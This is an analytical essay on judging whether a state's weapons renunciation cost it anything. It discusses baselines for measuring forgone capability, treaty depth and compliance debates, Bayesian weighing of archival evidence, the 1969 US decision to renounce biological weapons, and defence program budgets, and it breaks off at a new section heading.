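# Evidence for judging whether a state's weapons renunciation cost it anything

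## What counts as a cost and how evidence is weighed

States sometimes renounce weapons together, as five naval powers did when they limited their battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, or alone, as the United States did when it gave up biological weapons in 1969. From outside, a government that cancels a weapon it was about to build and its officers badly wanted can look the same as one that renounces a weapon nobody in its defence ministry had ever asked for. Both announce a sacrifice, so other evidence is needed to tell which of them made one.

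A rival that gave a promise in return would like to know whether the renunciation cost the other state anything. People who want new agreements, lately on artificial intelligence, should want to know too if they cite the old ones as proof that states will accept real limits on their power, because the old agreements prove this only if they limited something.

A *renunciation* is a state's declared decision, alone or by treaty, not to have, build or use a kind of weapon. *Restraint* is the broader term for not doing something a state could do, whether or not it declares this. Restraint is *costless* when the state does what it would have done anyway, and *costly* when the state gives up a capability it would otherwise have had. Both definitions depend on the *baseline*, an estimate of what the state would have done without the renunciation. Historians can count the missiles a state has, but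 they have to infer how many it would have had without the treaty, and many disputes about whether a renunciation cost anything are disputes about that inference.

### Costs that get mixed up

Under these definitions, the cost of renouncing a weapon is lost military capability, meaning what the armed forces could have done at some date with the weapon and cannot do without it. The loss is net of substitutes, so if a bomber does a scrapped missile's job at the same price, the state has lost almost no capability, however many missiles it scrapped. Whether the state struck a good bargain is a separate question. A state that gives up a weapon it wanted may end up both safer and richer if its rival does the same, but its restraint still had a cost, even though the bargain was worth it.

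A state can also lose a future option without losing any capability it planned to have. This happens when it closes a production line, lets its weapon designers move to other work, or accepts a legal ban on reversing its decision. The option's value depends on how likely the state was to want the weapon later, and how badly. Archives are poor evidence of this because officials seldom write plans for circumstances they do not expect.

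Money already spent on a weapon is not a cost of renouncing it, though ministers like to quote the figure. Suppose a state has spent $4 billion on a weapon that needs another $1 billion to finish, and then renounces it. The state gives up a finished weapon and saves $1 billion, but the $4 billion was gone either way. The past spending is some evidence that the state wanted the weapon at the time, since governments rarely put $4 billion into things they do not want, but the state may no longer have wanted it when it renounced it.

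Giving up a weapon can hurt one military service without hurting the state as a whole. If a government gives up an air force missile under a treaty and moves the money to the navy, the air force loses budget, posts and standing, but the state may lose nothing. The air force's generals will complain at length in documents that survive, and a historian who reads only the air force's files will conclude that the treaty badly damaged national defence.

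Agreements can also impose costs unrelated to the weapon. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) points out that inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no prohibited weapons may also learn about other capabilities there, or learn how to attack it. Renouncing a weapon can therefore have a real cost even for a state that never wanted it, so resistance to an agreement is weaker evidence of wanting the weapon than it looks. Soviet leaders in the early Cold War objected to inspection partly because they thought that openness to Western audiences would make their own citizens doubt the system. We can therefore infer rather little from their objections about how much they wanted the weapons.

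### How restraint can come free

Renouncing a weapon can cost a state nothing in at least four ways. The state may never have wanted the weapon because it had no mission for it. It may have wanted the weapon once but since replaced it, so it gives up the old model while producing the new one. It may have lacked the technology or money to acquire the weapon. This last case is arguably not restraint, which means not doing what one could do, but it is still a renunciation, and governments get the same credit for it. Or the state may have abandoned the programme years earlier, for its own reasons, and signed the pledge afterwards.

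These cases are worth distinguishing because they leave different evidence. If a weapon was unwanted, the files contain no military requirement for it. If it was replaced, the budget includes a successor. Failed tests and rising cost estimates suggest that a weapon was out of reach, and an abandoned weapon has a cancellation date before the talks began. The cases also differ in how long renunciation costs the state nothing. A state that lacks the technology in one decade may have it in the next, and a pledge that cost nothing when it was signed then becomes costly.

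### Easy pieces and shallow treaties

Political scientists encountered this problem in a dispute about compliance. By the early 1990s, a group of scholars whom critics called the managerial school held that states mostly keep their treaties, for reasons that have little to do with punishment. They attributed violations mainly to vague wording, weak administrations and social or economic upheaval, and so recommended better management through clearer dispute procedures, technical and financial help, and more openness. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but thought the managerial school had drawn the wrong lesson from it. They argued that states keep their treaties largely because most treaties require only modest departures from what the states would have done anyway.

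They made the point with a story about school orchestras. A music teacher complains that budget cuts are ruining school music. A sceptical school board member who supported the cuts attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts, and counts the mistakes. Both counts are low and about the same, although the orchestras in her district now hold 75% fewer rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals do nothing for an orchestra. She has missed that orchestras choose their own programmes. Players who rehearse less can avoid mistakes by playing Haydn instead of Mahler, so she can't judge the effect of the cuts without allowing for the difficulty of the music. States choose their treaties in the same way, so a clean record of compliance may mean either that they keep hard promises or that they make easy ones.

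The difficulty of the music corresponds to *depth of cooperation*. Ideally, Downs and colleagues would measure depth by how much of the benefit of perfect cooperation a treaty captures. Since nobody knows what the perfect treaty would look like, they instead use the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The best baseline would be a trustworthy theoretical estimate of what states would have done. If there isn't one, they suggest using either the status quo at the time of signature or a projection from the yearly rate of change before signature. They call both estimates crude, which is fair.

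They argue that deeper treaties give states more reason to cheat. In their model, two states start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. As the cuts get bigger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but no punishment of this kind is long enough to sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Strong enforcement clauses might therefore be an indirect sign that the parties expected the treaty to hurt them. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) tested the link between depth and enforcement on fifty environmental agreements and found a correlation of 0.74. Only ten of the agreements named a specific sanction or sanctioning procedure, fines, or domestic enforcement.

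That is a strong correlation, but Downs and his co-workers scored depth by how far behaviour had changed from the status quo at signature, so a change that was coming anyway counts as depth. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. It looks deep on a status quo baseline because emissions fell a long way. Yet the 1996 article classed it as shallow, on the grounds that most of the cutbacks came before ratification and that polluters were ready to make them voluntarily.

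### Arms treaties and the choice of baseline

The 1996 article, reprinted in shortened form in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2007), then discusses the arms agreements that the United States had made since 1945. Some, such as the hot line between Washington and Moscow, do not limit weapons. Others limit weapons that nobody was going to build. When the superpowers agreed to keep certain weapons out of outer space, off the seabed and out of Antarctica, neither had cost-effective plans for major weapons systems in those places, or a strategic mission that seemed to need them. Four decades without a reported violation are less impressive given that neither side had an evident reason to violate the agreements. Downs and his co-authors grant that reassurance about a rival's intentions is valuable, and that each side probably expected the other to retaliate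 in kind if it broke an agreement.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union are a harder test, because both sides had thousands of the weapons in question and were still improving them. Downs and colleagues judged both resulting agreements to be shallow. The Interim Agreement of 1972 (SALT I) froze launchers for intercontinental missiles, but the United States had none under construction and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it was building. Both could add missiles on submarines, and neither accepted much limit on improving its missiles. SALT II, signed in 1979, did require significant cuts in launchers and bombers, but it also allowed 40% more intercontinental missiles with multiple warheads by 1985. Together with the cruise missiles that each bomber could carry, this raised the permitted total of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%. The arms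 control scholar Jozef Goldblat, whom Downs and colleagues cite, found that the limits fitted the programmes both sides had already projected.

I would not call this reading wrong, but it uses more than one ruler.

 

The baseline is the status quo for SALT I and the two sides' planned programmes for SALT II, although the latter is neither of the fallbacks originally proposed. Defenders of SALT I used a third baseline. According to an archival text on the agreements from the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), they compared the agreed levels with those they presumed for five years later without an agreement, and purposely ignored the levels at the start of the talks. By that comparison SALT I halted Soviet momentum, but measured against the status quo it halted nothing, since a freeze requires no reduction from current levels. The choice of baseline makes little difference for American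 land-based launchers, because the United States was building none. For Soviet launchers, the result depends almost entirely on how many more Moscow would have started after finishing those under way, which cannot be determined from the treaty text.

Later agreements cut much further. The START treaty of 1991 reduced the strategic delivery vehicles it covered by about 30% and warheads by 40%, which is deep by either fallback baseline. But Downs and his co-authors hesitate to rely on this result, because both baselines describe the behaviour of a Soviet system near its end. They remark that nobody would measure the depth of NATO by comparing Germany's conduct during the Second World War with its conduct afterwards. The objection is stronger for START, signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, than for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, signed four years before.

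### The managerial reply

The managerial school had made arguments that could help answer the criticism before it appeared. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) thought nobody could measure how often states comply, and they treated a general tendency to comply as a working assumption. Their more interesting claim is that a state's interests can change during negotiations, so the agreement it reaches is not simply its original plan minus concessions. In Washington, an arms control position has to go through the national security staff, the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Central Intelligence Agency and several others, each with its own aims. The bargaining goes on for years, and officials may discover that they want something different by the end.

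If negotiations change how useful a government thinks a weapon is, they also change the baseline for measuring what giving it up cost. A review from the last month of talks that dismisses the weapon as useless might record a view that the talks produced, so it is safer to take the baseline from before they began. Cost also differs from effect. An agreement that persuades a government it never needed a weapon has changed its behaviour a great deal but, by the time of signature, has cost it very little.

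Chayes and Chayes also defend weak treaties. They argue that a loose agreement, of the sort critics dismiss as the lowest common denominator, may be the start of more serious attention to a problem. They also treat the care governments take over drafting as a sign that governments expect treaties to constrain them. This is only partly convincing as evidence of cost, because Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that some of the care goes into limiting the state's own commitment. A government that drafts carefully enough can sign a treaty without giving up anything it values.

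Their argument about what happens after signature is stronger. They argue that without the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 agreement that limited defences against missiles, the Soviet Union could lawfully have built a large defensive system, and the United States would have made a suitable military or political response. Building the same system in breach of the treaty would have provoked widespread hostility and put cooperation at risk for a long time. The pledge therefore makes a later change of mind more damaging, whether or not anyone planned one at the time.

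A costless pledge can bind a later government in this way, and Downs and colleagues also use the ABM Treaty as an example. In 1972 neither side had the technology or the budget for a major missile defense system. Soviet efforts in the late 1960s had produced only a sparse system around Moscow, and the United States had announced only a thin one, against a Chinese attack or an accidental launch. As the technology improved, the gap widened between what the treaty permitted and what the United States would have built without it. The treaty thus became deeper although its central bargain stayed the same, and it came under growing strain. A claim that a renunciation was costless therefore needs to include the date to which it applies.

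But the penalty for breach can be milder than Chayes and Chayes suggest. The Soviet Union violated the ABM Treaty with a radar at Krasnoyarsk. As Egel and Vaynman note, the treaty survived, the superpowers concluded the 1987 missile treaty anyway, and the Soviet side addressed the violation only in 1989. A radar is a lesser breach than a nationwide missile defence, but a later government may still find that an old pledge only partly constrains it.

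### One cap, four answers

The number of weapons a state appears to have forgone can depend heavily on the baseline. In a hypothetical case, a state has 200 missiles and accepts a cap of 250. The number it has forgone after five years is the number it would have had by then without the cap, minus 250, with any negative result counted as zero.

| Baseline | Missiles in year five without the cap | Missiles forgone |
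|---|---:|---:|
| Status quo at signature | 200 | 0 |
| Earlier trend of 20 more a year | 300 | 50 |
| Official plan | 400 | 150 |
| Official plan, if the legislature funds 60% of the planned increase | 320 | 70 |

The same cap costs this state 150 missiles when measured against its plan, but nothing when measured against its current arsenal. A spokesman who wants to advertise the sacrifice will cite the plan, while an opponent who thinks the treaty is a sham will cite the current arsenal, and may add that the state is free to build another 50 missiles.

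Each baseline can mislead in a different way. The status quo ignores changes already under way, so a state that accepts a cap in the middle of a build-up appears to give up nothing, while a state that was already shrinking its forces appears to make a sacrifice when it agrees to a cut. A trend assumes that the next five years would have resembled the last five, so it shows a sacrifice where there was none if the build-up was about to stop because the armed forces had nearly all the missiles they wanted. An official plan can overstate what the state would have built, because officers ask for more than they expect to get, and a government about to negotiate may pad its plans with missiles that it intends to trade away.

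The fourth row is an attempt to correct for this by supposing that the legislature funds 60% of the 200 extra missiles in the plan, or 120, for a total of 320. This is probably the best of the four estimates if the 60% is based on evidence, such as a comparison of the state's earlier plans with what its legislature funded. The estimate is worthless if the historian chose 60% because the result looked sensible.

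The result also depends on when the cost is assessed. On the trend, the state would not have reached the cap of 250 missiles until halfway through the third year. An assessment after two years would have found no cost, because the baseline was then only 240 missiles.

It is sounder to calculate the loss under each of the four baselines and then average the losses than to average the baselines first. With equal weights, the first method gives an average loss of 67.5 missiles. Averaging the baselines first gives 305 missiles and a loss of only 55. This figure is lower because the state has 50 unused places under the cap in the status quo baseline, and averaging first lets those places offset losses under the other baselines. That offset makes no sense, because only one of the four futures would have happened.

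### From documents to odds

Choosing between baselines requires evidence of what people in the government intended, which tends to be fragmentary, such as a memo, a budget line, or a general's complaint. In *process tracing*, political scientists follow a single decision step by step and ask, at each step, what evidence they would expect to find under each rival explanation.

If a renunciation deprived a state of a weapon it would otherwise have had, somebody with influence should have wanted that weapon or been starting to want it. A historian who has the complete files and finds no requirement for it, no funding and no champion can largely drop the claim. Finding a champion adds little support, since most weapons have one somewhere. This is a *hoop test*, which a true explanation will almost always pass but many false ones will too.

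Passing a *smoking-gun test* strongly supports a claim, but failing one barely weakens it. An order from the defence minister cancelling the weapon as worthless, dated a year before anyone proposed talks, would come close to proving that the later pledge cost the state nothing. Failure to find such an order proves almost nothing, because ministers end many programmes without leaving such a clear record.

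Most documents do neither job. They shift the balance somewhat, and Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the arithmetic. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the document = odds before the document × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the document if the restraint was costless, divided by the probability of finding it if the restraint was costly. A document with a ratio of 1 does not help to decide between the two. The complete files with no champion in them and the minister's cancellation order would both have very large ratios, which would be strong evidence that the restraint was costless.

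Take a state that has renounced a weapon outright, and start from even odds, 1 to 1, that its restraint was costless. The historian finds a secret review that calls the weapon useless. Officials writing in secret have less reason to perform for the public, so suppose that such a review is four times likelier if the restraint was costless. The odds go to 4 to 1, or 80%. Next the historian finds that money to buy the weapon was still in the forward plan when the government signed. That is awkward for the view that nobody wanted it. With a ratio of 1/4 the odds fall back to 1 to 1. Finally there is a letter in which the service that would have operated the weapon demands compensation for losing it, what political scientists call a *side payment*. This counts for less than the money, because a service has reason to ask for compensation whether or not it has lost anything, so give it a ratio of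 1/2. The whole calculation is

1 × 4 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/2

Odds of 1 to 2 are a probability of one third that the restraint was costless.

These ratios are illustrative, because no one has data on how often governments write dismissive reviews of weapons they secretly want. Another historian could reasonably think the review eight times as likely if the renunciation was costless, which would bring the answer to one half. A third who kept the original ratios but started at 3 to 1 instead of even odds would finish at 60%. The exercise is useful because it makes people specify where they disagree, so that two historians who differ about the review, for example, can find out who commissioned it.

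A more serious difficulty is that the multiplication works only if the documents are independent of one another, both assuming the restraint was costless and assuming it was costly. Real documents are often copied from or based on others. If the service took the figure in its demand for compensation from the forward plan, the demand adds almost nothing once the historian has counted the plan. Its ratio should then be close to 1, and the probability of costlessness is one half, not one third. Errors in the other direction can be far larger. If five departments each file a memo repeating the secret review, and the historian gives each memo a ratio of 4, the odds reach 1,024 to 1 even though all five memos repeat a single opinion. The ratio for each new document has to allow for everything already counted, so in practice the historian has to find out who wrote it and which documents the writer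 was using.

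## Declassified policy reviews

A policy review is an internal government study that sets out options, agency positions and a recommendation before a decision. Officials exaggerate even in secret papers, but a review lets rival departments contradict them. It also leaves papers written by several people, which helps a historian distinguish those who held an opinion from those who merely copied it.

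### The chain of papers

Under Richard Nixon, who became US president in January 1969, a review began when Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, sent the departments concerned a National Security Study Memorandum (NSSM) ordering a study. The memorandum shows what the White House wanted to find out, and the letters leading up to it show who wanted the question asked and sometimes why.

Officials from several agencies then wrote a joint paper with options and the arguments for and against each. If an armed service had a military requirement for the weapon, that requirement should appear in the paper. Where drafts survive, they also show which agency got which passage changed. The staff of the National Security Council (NSC), where the president discussed defence and foreign policy with senior officials, then summarised the paper. These summaries are usefully blunt, but the staff decided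 what to leave out, and a busy cabinet member may have read nothing else.

Minutes of the meetings that followed show whether anyone would defend in person the position that the paper attributed to their department. The final document is a National Security Decision Memorandum (NSDM), which contains the president's orders. It is the best evidence of what the government renounced, but it seldom gives the reasons.

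### The 1969 review of biological weapons

The chain of documents behind the US decision to renounce biological weapons survives almost whole. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, part of the official record of US foreign policy, lists more than two dozen papers between the first request for a study and the president's decision. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, made the request on 30 April 1969. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, reports that Laird wanted the study because he expected growing criticism of the government's chemical and biological programmes, a political reason unrelated to the weapons' usefulness.

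Kissinger issued the order, NSSM 59, on 28 May. He asked for a review of the threat from other countries, the usefulness of the weapons, testing, stockpiles and research. He also asked whether the United States should ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Pentagon was late with its contribution, and Kissinger had to move the deadline to 5 October.

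Laird told Warren Nutter, the assistant secretary responsible for the work, to consult him as the Pentagon's papers were drafted, and added by hand that he hoped Nutter would handle one item "as per my instruction". At a staff meeting, Laird had said that the government should stop using the term CBW, for chemical and biological warfare, because it combined two separate programmes. The first item of the president's November decision abolished the term.

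The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* was ready on 15 October 1969, and the National Security Council staff summarised it for a meeting on 30 October. They wrote that the United States had no comprehensive or coherent policy on these weapons. They described biological agents as cheap and so toxic that a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles. But nobody could confine the effects to a target or predict them well.

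The staff thought lethal biological agents were useful mainly for killing populations, and probably redundant for that purpose once the superpowers were exchanging nuclear weapons. Retaliating with them would be slow, because the United States would have to detect an attack, deliver a counterattack, and then wait for the enemy to fall ill. The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility". They saw slightly more use for incapacitating agents, which are meant to make people ill without killing them. These might help a country that struck first against an unprepared enemy that could not escalate, by which the staff meant third-world countries.

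The summary also records that the government had stopped replacing its stocks of biological agents, which decay and need replenishing every year. The staff's example was wheat rust, a fungus that attacks crops, at 16 tons and $800,000 a year. The government had stopped only until the review was over, and it could have paused for a few months even if it badly wanted the weapon, so the halt is weak evidence of what it would have done without the renunciation. The price is more informative. The agent cost only $50,000 a ton, so saving money can hardly have been the main reason to give it up, and the government must have thought the weapon worth very little or the political trouble of keeping it considerable.

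There were four options: a full capability including lethal agents, incapacitating agents only, research for both offence and defence, or research for defence alone. Laird's office recommended the last. The staff noted that a full capability would require expanding current programmes. Compared with the status quo, the United States therefore stood to lose a modest programme, and would have lost a full capability only if it would otherwise have paid to build one.

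### The Joint Chiefs' position

The papers from October do not support Laird's later recollection that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had not objected to giving up biological weapons. If he were right, the renunciation would seem to have sacrificed very little, since the people who would have used the weapons did not mind losing them.

The NSC staff were not sure what the Joint Chiefs wanted. They wrote that all agencies opposed a full capability, "except possibly JCS", and repeated the qualification for the next two options. On defensive research, they wrote that all other agencies agreed with Laird's office, and somebody added "except JCS" by hand. The National Security Council's *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, which Kissinger had for the meeting, described general agreement on defensive research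 but warned that the Chiefs might want to keep an offensive capability.

The minutes in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969) record that Kissinger asked whether the Chiefs favoured a full capability, and their representative, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, said they did. Vannoy said the Chiefs had proposed changes to the paper to balance the pros and cons better. Richard Pedersen of the State Department thought some of the changes would cause his department trouble.

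Vannoy also argued that biological weapons would be highly effective against a civilian population and would give the United States more ways to respond to an attack. As an example of using incapacitating agents, he described an assault on an island with an agent that would cause a high fever within two to four days and keep people ill for a week or ten days. He conceded that some of the weaker people would die. When Kissinger asked whether General Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, would argue for flexible response to the president, Vannoy said the Chiefs' staff would recommend it.

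At the end of October the Joint Chiefs did object, or at least their representative did so in their name. Laird may have been remembering a later stage, after they had seen that they were outnumbered and dropped the matter, or he may not have considered a staff officer's position much of an objection. Both explanations are guesses. The handwritten "except JCS" is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody knows who wrote it or when. If one of Kissinger's staff wrote it during the meeting, it only repeats what Vannoy said there.

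The Chiefs' objection may deserve limited weight. They argued for a great deal that autumn, including a much larger chemical capability than any other agency would support. Vannoy himself said that the United States had no militarily significant quantities of lethal biological agents. Vincent McRae of the White House science office thought the military would rarely choose biological weapons because of their incubation period and uncertain effect on people, and he said there was little data even for the island case.

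The November decision left the status of toxins, the poisons that living things produce, unclear, and Kissinger soon ordered a separate review of them in *National Security Study Memorandum 85*. By Wampler's account, the toxin stockpile included 23,000 cartridges of lethal botulinum toxin, but the Chiefs thought only an incapacitating toxin was worth further research. Because they were selective, their interest in incapacitating weapons seems more than reflexive. Giving up these weapons was probably a loss for the armed forces, but only in a rare kind of operation, and the evidence that the weapons would work was thin.

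### The president's decision

The Review Group sent the joint paper back for revision. The revised version of *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents*, dated 10 November 1969, repeats that the United States had never had a fully developed policy on either kind of weapon. A week later, Ronald Spiers, who chaired the group that wrote it, advised the Secretary of State to support Laird on biological weapons.

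Nixon and the NSC met on 18 November. The State Department's summary describes a discussion mainly about chemical weapons, with some time spent on the Geneva Protocol, so biological weapons were probably not the main dispute by then. A draft of the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum* (1969) seems to date from the day before, and it already opens by stating that the president "has decided". Officials often prepare such drafts in advance, and this one may reflect only what one department hoped for. Still, a historian should not assume that the arguments in the meeting decided the matter.

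Nixon announced his decision on 25 November. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) renounced lethal biological weapons and all other methods of biological warfare. It confined the programme to research for defence, including research into offensive aspects where defence required it. Laird was to recommend how to dispose of the stocks, and the United States would support the principles of a British draft treaty against biological warfare.

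Wampler notes that a Senate committee found in 1975 that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had violated the ban by keeping a small stock of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. A decision memorandum is evidence only of what a president ordered, so other records are needed to show whether everyone obeyed.

### The comparison with chemical weapons

The officials who judged one unpopular weapon useless in 1969 also reviewed chemical weapons, which were unpopular too, and treated them differently. This suggests that they did not call a weapon useless just because it was unpopular.

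| Agency | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Research for defence only | Keep a retaliatory capability, but cut the stocks and make no more until binary weapons are ready |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Keep a full capability, including lethal agents | Keep a retaliatory capability and enlarge it |
| State Department | Officials would advise opposing the Chiefs | Support Laird, with a presidential decision before any binary production |
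| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Research for defence only | Keep a lethal capability until the future of binary weapons and arms control is clearer |

Binary weapons carry their ingredients separately and mix them into a nerve agent on the way to the target, which makes them safer to store. The United States already had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, including roughly 13,000 tons of mustard gas that Laird's office wanted to destroy or detoxify. Nixon's order, NSDM 35, kept a chemical force to deter attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed. Wampler is therefore wrong to say in his introduction that Nixon also ended all offensive chemical programmes.

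The National Security Council staff described a military use for lethal chemicals. The chemicals act quickly, and an army that retaliates with them forces the attacker's soldiers to wear the same masks and heavy clothing as its own. Biological agents had no comparable use on a battlefield. Nuclear weapons were a possible substitute for both, as critics of chemical retaliation pointed out, but the government kept the chemicals anyway. So the existence of nuclear weapons was not enough to make these officials give up a weapon that had a military use of its own.

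This makes the verdict on biological weapons more believable, but it mostly shows how they ranked against chemical weapons. The case for chemical weapons was not especially rigorous. The staff observed that it did not explain what use they would be once a war had gone nuclear, or how likely a war with chemical but no nuclear weapons was. Kissinger said it was inconceivable that the United States would rely on chemical weapons if it were attacked in Western Europe. When he asked what an adequate capability would be, Vannoy answered 8 tons per division per day, enough to help destroy the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact's forces. Only the Chiefs supported full-scale chemical retaliation, which would cost at least $2 billion to $3 billion according to the talking points.

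Over a year later, in its *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program* (1971), the NSC Under Secretaries Committee was still asking for a study of what an adequate capability was. The government had decided to keep chemical weapons without knowing how much was enough. Although the review had kept them, Laird himself recommended a treaty in July 1972 against producing lethal chemicals for weapons or transferring them, according to the State Department.

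There is also a less flattering explanation for the contrast. Separating the two programmes made it easier to give up the less useful one and keep the other, which might ease pressure on the chemical stocks. No paper proves that Laird planned this, but even if he did, his choice of which programme to give up shows which one he valued less.

### A review of weather modification

The United States also reviewed weather modification as a weapon before it joined the ENMOD convention, the 1977 treaty against hostile use of techniques that modify the environment. American aircraft had secretly seeded clouds over Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War, so anyone judging it needed classified records.

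The State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* show that it took some effort to get a review of weather modification as a military weapon. In June 1973 Kenneth Rush, who chaired the NSC's Under Secretaries Committee, asked Nixon for one and for an instruction to the Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs to hand over all the data it needed. By the autumn Senator Claiborne Pell had a resolution calling for a treaty ban, and Kissinger, by then also Secretary of State, had to answer him. Rush urged Kissinger to examine the policy using classified as well as public information, with a restricted group if necessary. Kissinger scribbled an instruction to get a study memorandum, and later passed on Nixon's request that the Defense Department study the military side.

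That procedure differs from the one in 1969 because the department that would operate the weapon was given the job of assessing its military value alone, with no other agency to record a dissent. If such a department finds little value, that is fairly strong evidence, because the finding goes against its interest in keeping its options. A finding of high value is weaker evidence, since the department would be expected to reach it in any case. The timing is also a problem, because Pell's resolution was already before the Senate when Kissinger passed on the request, so the Pentagon's assessors knew that their findings might help or hurt a treaty. In 1969 Kissinger ordered the study three months before Britain presented its draft treaty, though the papers that judged the weapon came after the draft.

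### How reviews mislead

Officials sometimes write a review to justify what their superiors already want, and in 1969 they faced considerable pressure to support renunciation. Laird had asked for the review because he feared criticism, and he supervised his department's share of it. Eight days before the Review Group met, Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, wrote to Kissinger endorsing an earlier study by the president's scientific advisers, which had recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks. DuBridge wanted plenty of publicity if the president agreed. After the announcement, Wampler reports, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved as much.

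The finding of low utility may still be correct. A weapon that does little is attractive to renounce in public, so the political motive and the military judgement could easily both be genuine. But the staff mixed the two, writing in the same passage that a full capability had unacceptable political consequences and doubtful military value. To separate them, a historian would want opinions from people with nothing to gain from a renunciation. For this reason, Vannoy's admission about the lack of lethal stocks is more useful than another page from Kissinger's staff.

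Fewer people also reached this finding independently than there are documents reporting it. At the meeting, Kissinger argued that retaliation would be too slow because of delays in detecting the attack, delivering the counterattack and waiting for it to take effect. The staff summary lists the same delays in the same order. His talking points, which call the idea of biological retaliation doubtful, come from the same folder. These should count as roughly one opinion. The earlier scientific study is more independent, although DuBridge's letter endorsing it adds little to it.

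The records can disagree even on basic facts. The staff summary puts the American stock of a chemical incapacitant at about 10 tons, while Vannoy told the meeting it was 49 tons and not very good. Opinions of the biological programme also differed. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the programme as reaching fruition after 25 years of effort, just when Nixon ended it. This is compatible up to a point with the view that the programme was a failure, since a weapon can work without having a sensible use. But if the weapons worked as well as the reviewer believed, the staff overstated their unreliability, and Nixon gave up a more valuable option than the staff thought.

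Redactions can also mislead readers. In the National Security Council minutes that the National Archives released in 2012, a blank follows Kissinger's question about whether the Soviet Union might use biological weapons secretly. A suspicious reader would imagine that it hid an alarming intelligence report. The fuller text, released in 2019, shows that Edward Proctor of the CIA answered that the agency had no information on Soviet plans, and that what it did have was ambiguous at best. Other cuts hid the names of Portugal, Spain and the United Kingdom as countries that might store American chemical weapons. Both versions included the Chiefs' position, so the cuts did not affect that part of the argument, but a reader in 2012 could not have known that.

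A second copy of a declassified document sometimes restores passages censored in the first. According to Wampler, the government released the joint paper in 1996 and again in 1997 with different passages missing, so each copy fills some of the other's gaps. An earlier draft of NSDM 35 likewise supplied details that censors had cut from the signed version. This works only because different officials censored the copies, and they could just as easily have removed the same lines.

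Policy reviews are good for settling what a state lost by an old renunciation, but the delay in declassifying them makes them nearly useless to a rival judging a new one. The joint paper took 27 years to appear even in part, and the full minutes took 50. Soviet officials deciding how to respond to the American renunciation had neither, and some suspected that the United States had never stopped its program.

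A weapon may also appear to have little value on paper because the state intends to keep another weapon. Kissinger asked why the United States would need biological weapons if it was using nuclear ones. Vannoy replied that the need would depend on how much destruction the country wanted, and warned that a strict nuclear arms agreement might leave it with nothing to match a strong Soviet biological force. If the definition of cost allows for substitutes, Kissinger had the better argument in 1969, because no such agreement was in force. But his argument does not apply to a country without nuclear weapons, and everyone at the meeting agreed that countries could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones.

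## Program budgets

A *program budget* is the money requested, approved or planned for a named weapon year by year. It is often better evidence of what a government wanted than anything its officials wrote, because asking for money involves a trade-off. An admiral can tell a committee that a weapon is vital without giving anything up, but if his navy asks for $40 million to build it, the navy cannot easily ask for that money for something else. Budgets also appear quickly. Most American defence budgets come out before the money is spent, whereas historians waited 27 years for even a censored copy of the 1969 paper on biological weapons.

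### From request to money

Different figures in a budget are evidence of different people's intentions. A *request* is what the president asks Congress for, after the armed services, the Pentagon and the White House budget office have argued about it. An *authorization* is a law that permits a program and often caps its funding, but supplies no money. An *appropriation* supplies the money and lets the department sign contracts. A *multiyear plan* projects spending about five years ahead. Its later years are weak evidence because nobody has voted on them, and a minister may schedule a weapon for year five only to please a general.

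The US Congress has not always separated these steps so clearly. *Naval Race* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1938) describes an older procedure for authorizing a new warship, which had seven steps and took about four months. Then the 1921 law that created the Bureau of the Budget required departments to get the bureau's approval before asking Congress for funds. Under new congressional rules, the appropriations committee could fund only what a law from another committee had already authorized.

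People who quote a budget often blur the distinctions between actual, enacted and requested funding. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026), the Pentagon's summary of its plans for fiscal year 2027, lists $861.9 billion of actual funding for 2025, $1,009.1 billion enacted for 2026 and $1,450 billion requested for 2027. The request included $350 billion that depended on a further law Congress had yet to pass. That $350 billion included $39.2 billion of the $54 billion requested for autonomous and remotely operated systems. If the United States had renounced such systems just after making the request, a spokesman could have claimed a sacrifice of $54 billion, even though Congress had not yet granted any of that money.

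The Pentagon divides its spending into *program elements*, which group the resources for one purpose and each have a code and a title. A research element has a justification sheet that describes the mission, gives the funding for past, current and future years, lists what the contractors did last year and are expected to do next, and explains changes since the previous budget. Procurement sheets also give the number of weapons and the price of each.

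Several years of a program's budget sheets are more useful than one. If each year's sheet puts the weapon's first production money three years away, the service may like the weapon, but someone above it does not intend to buy it.

### Estimating what was forgone

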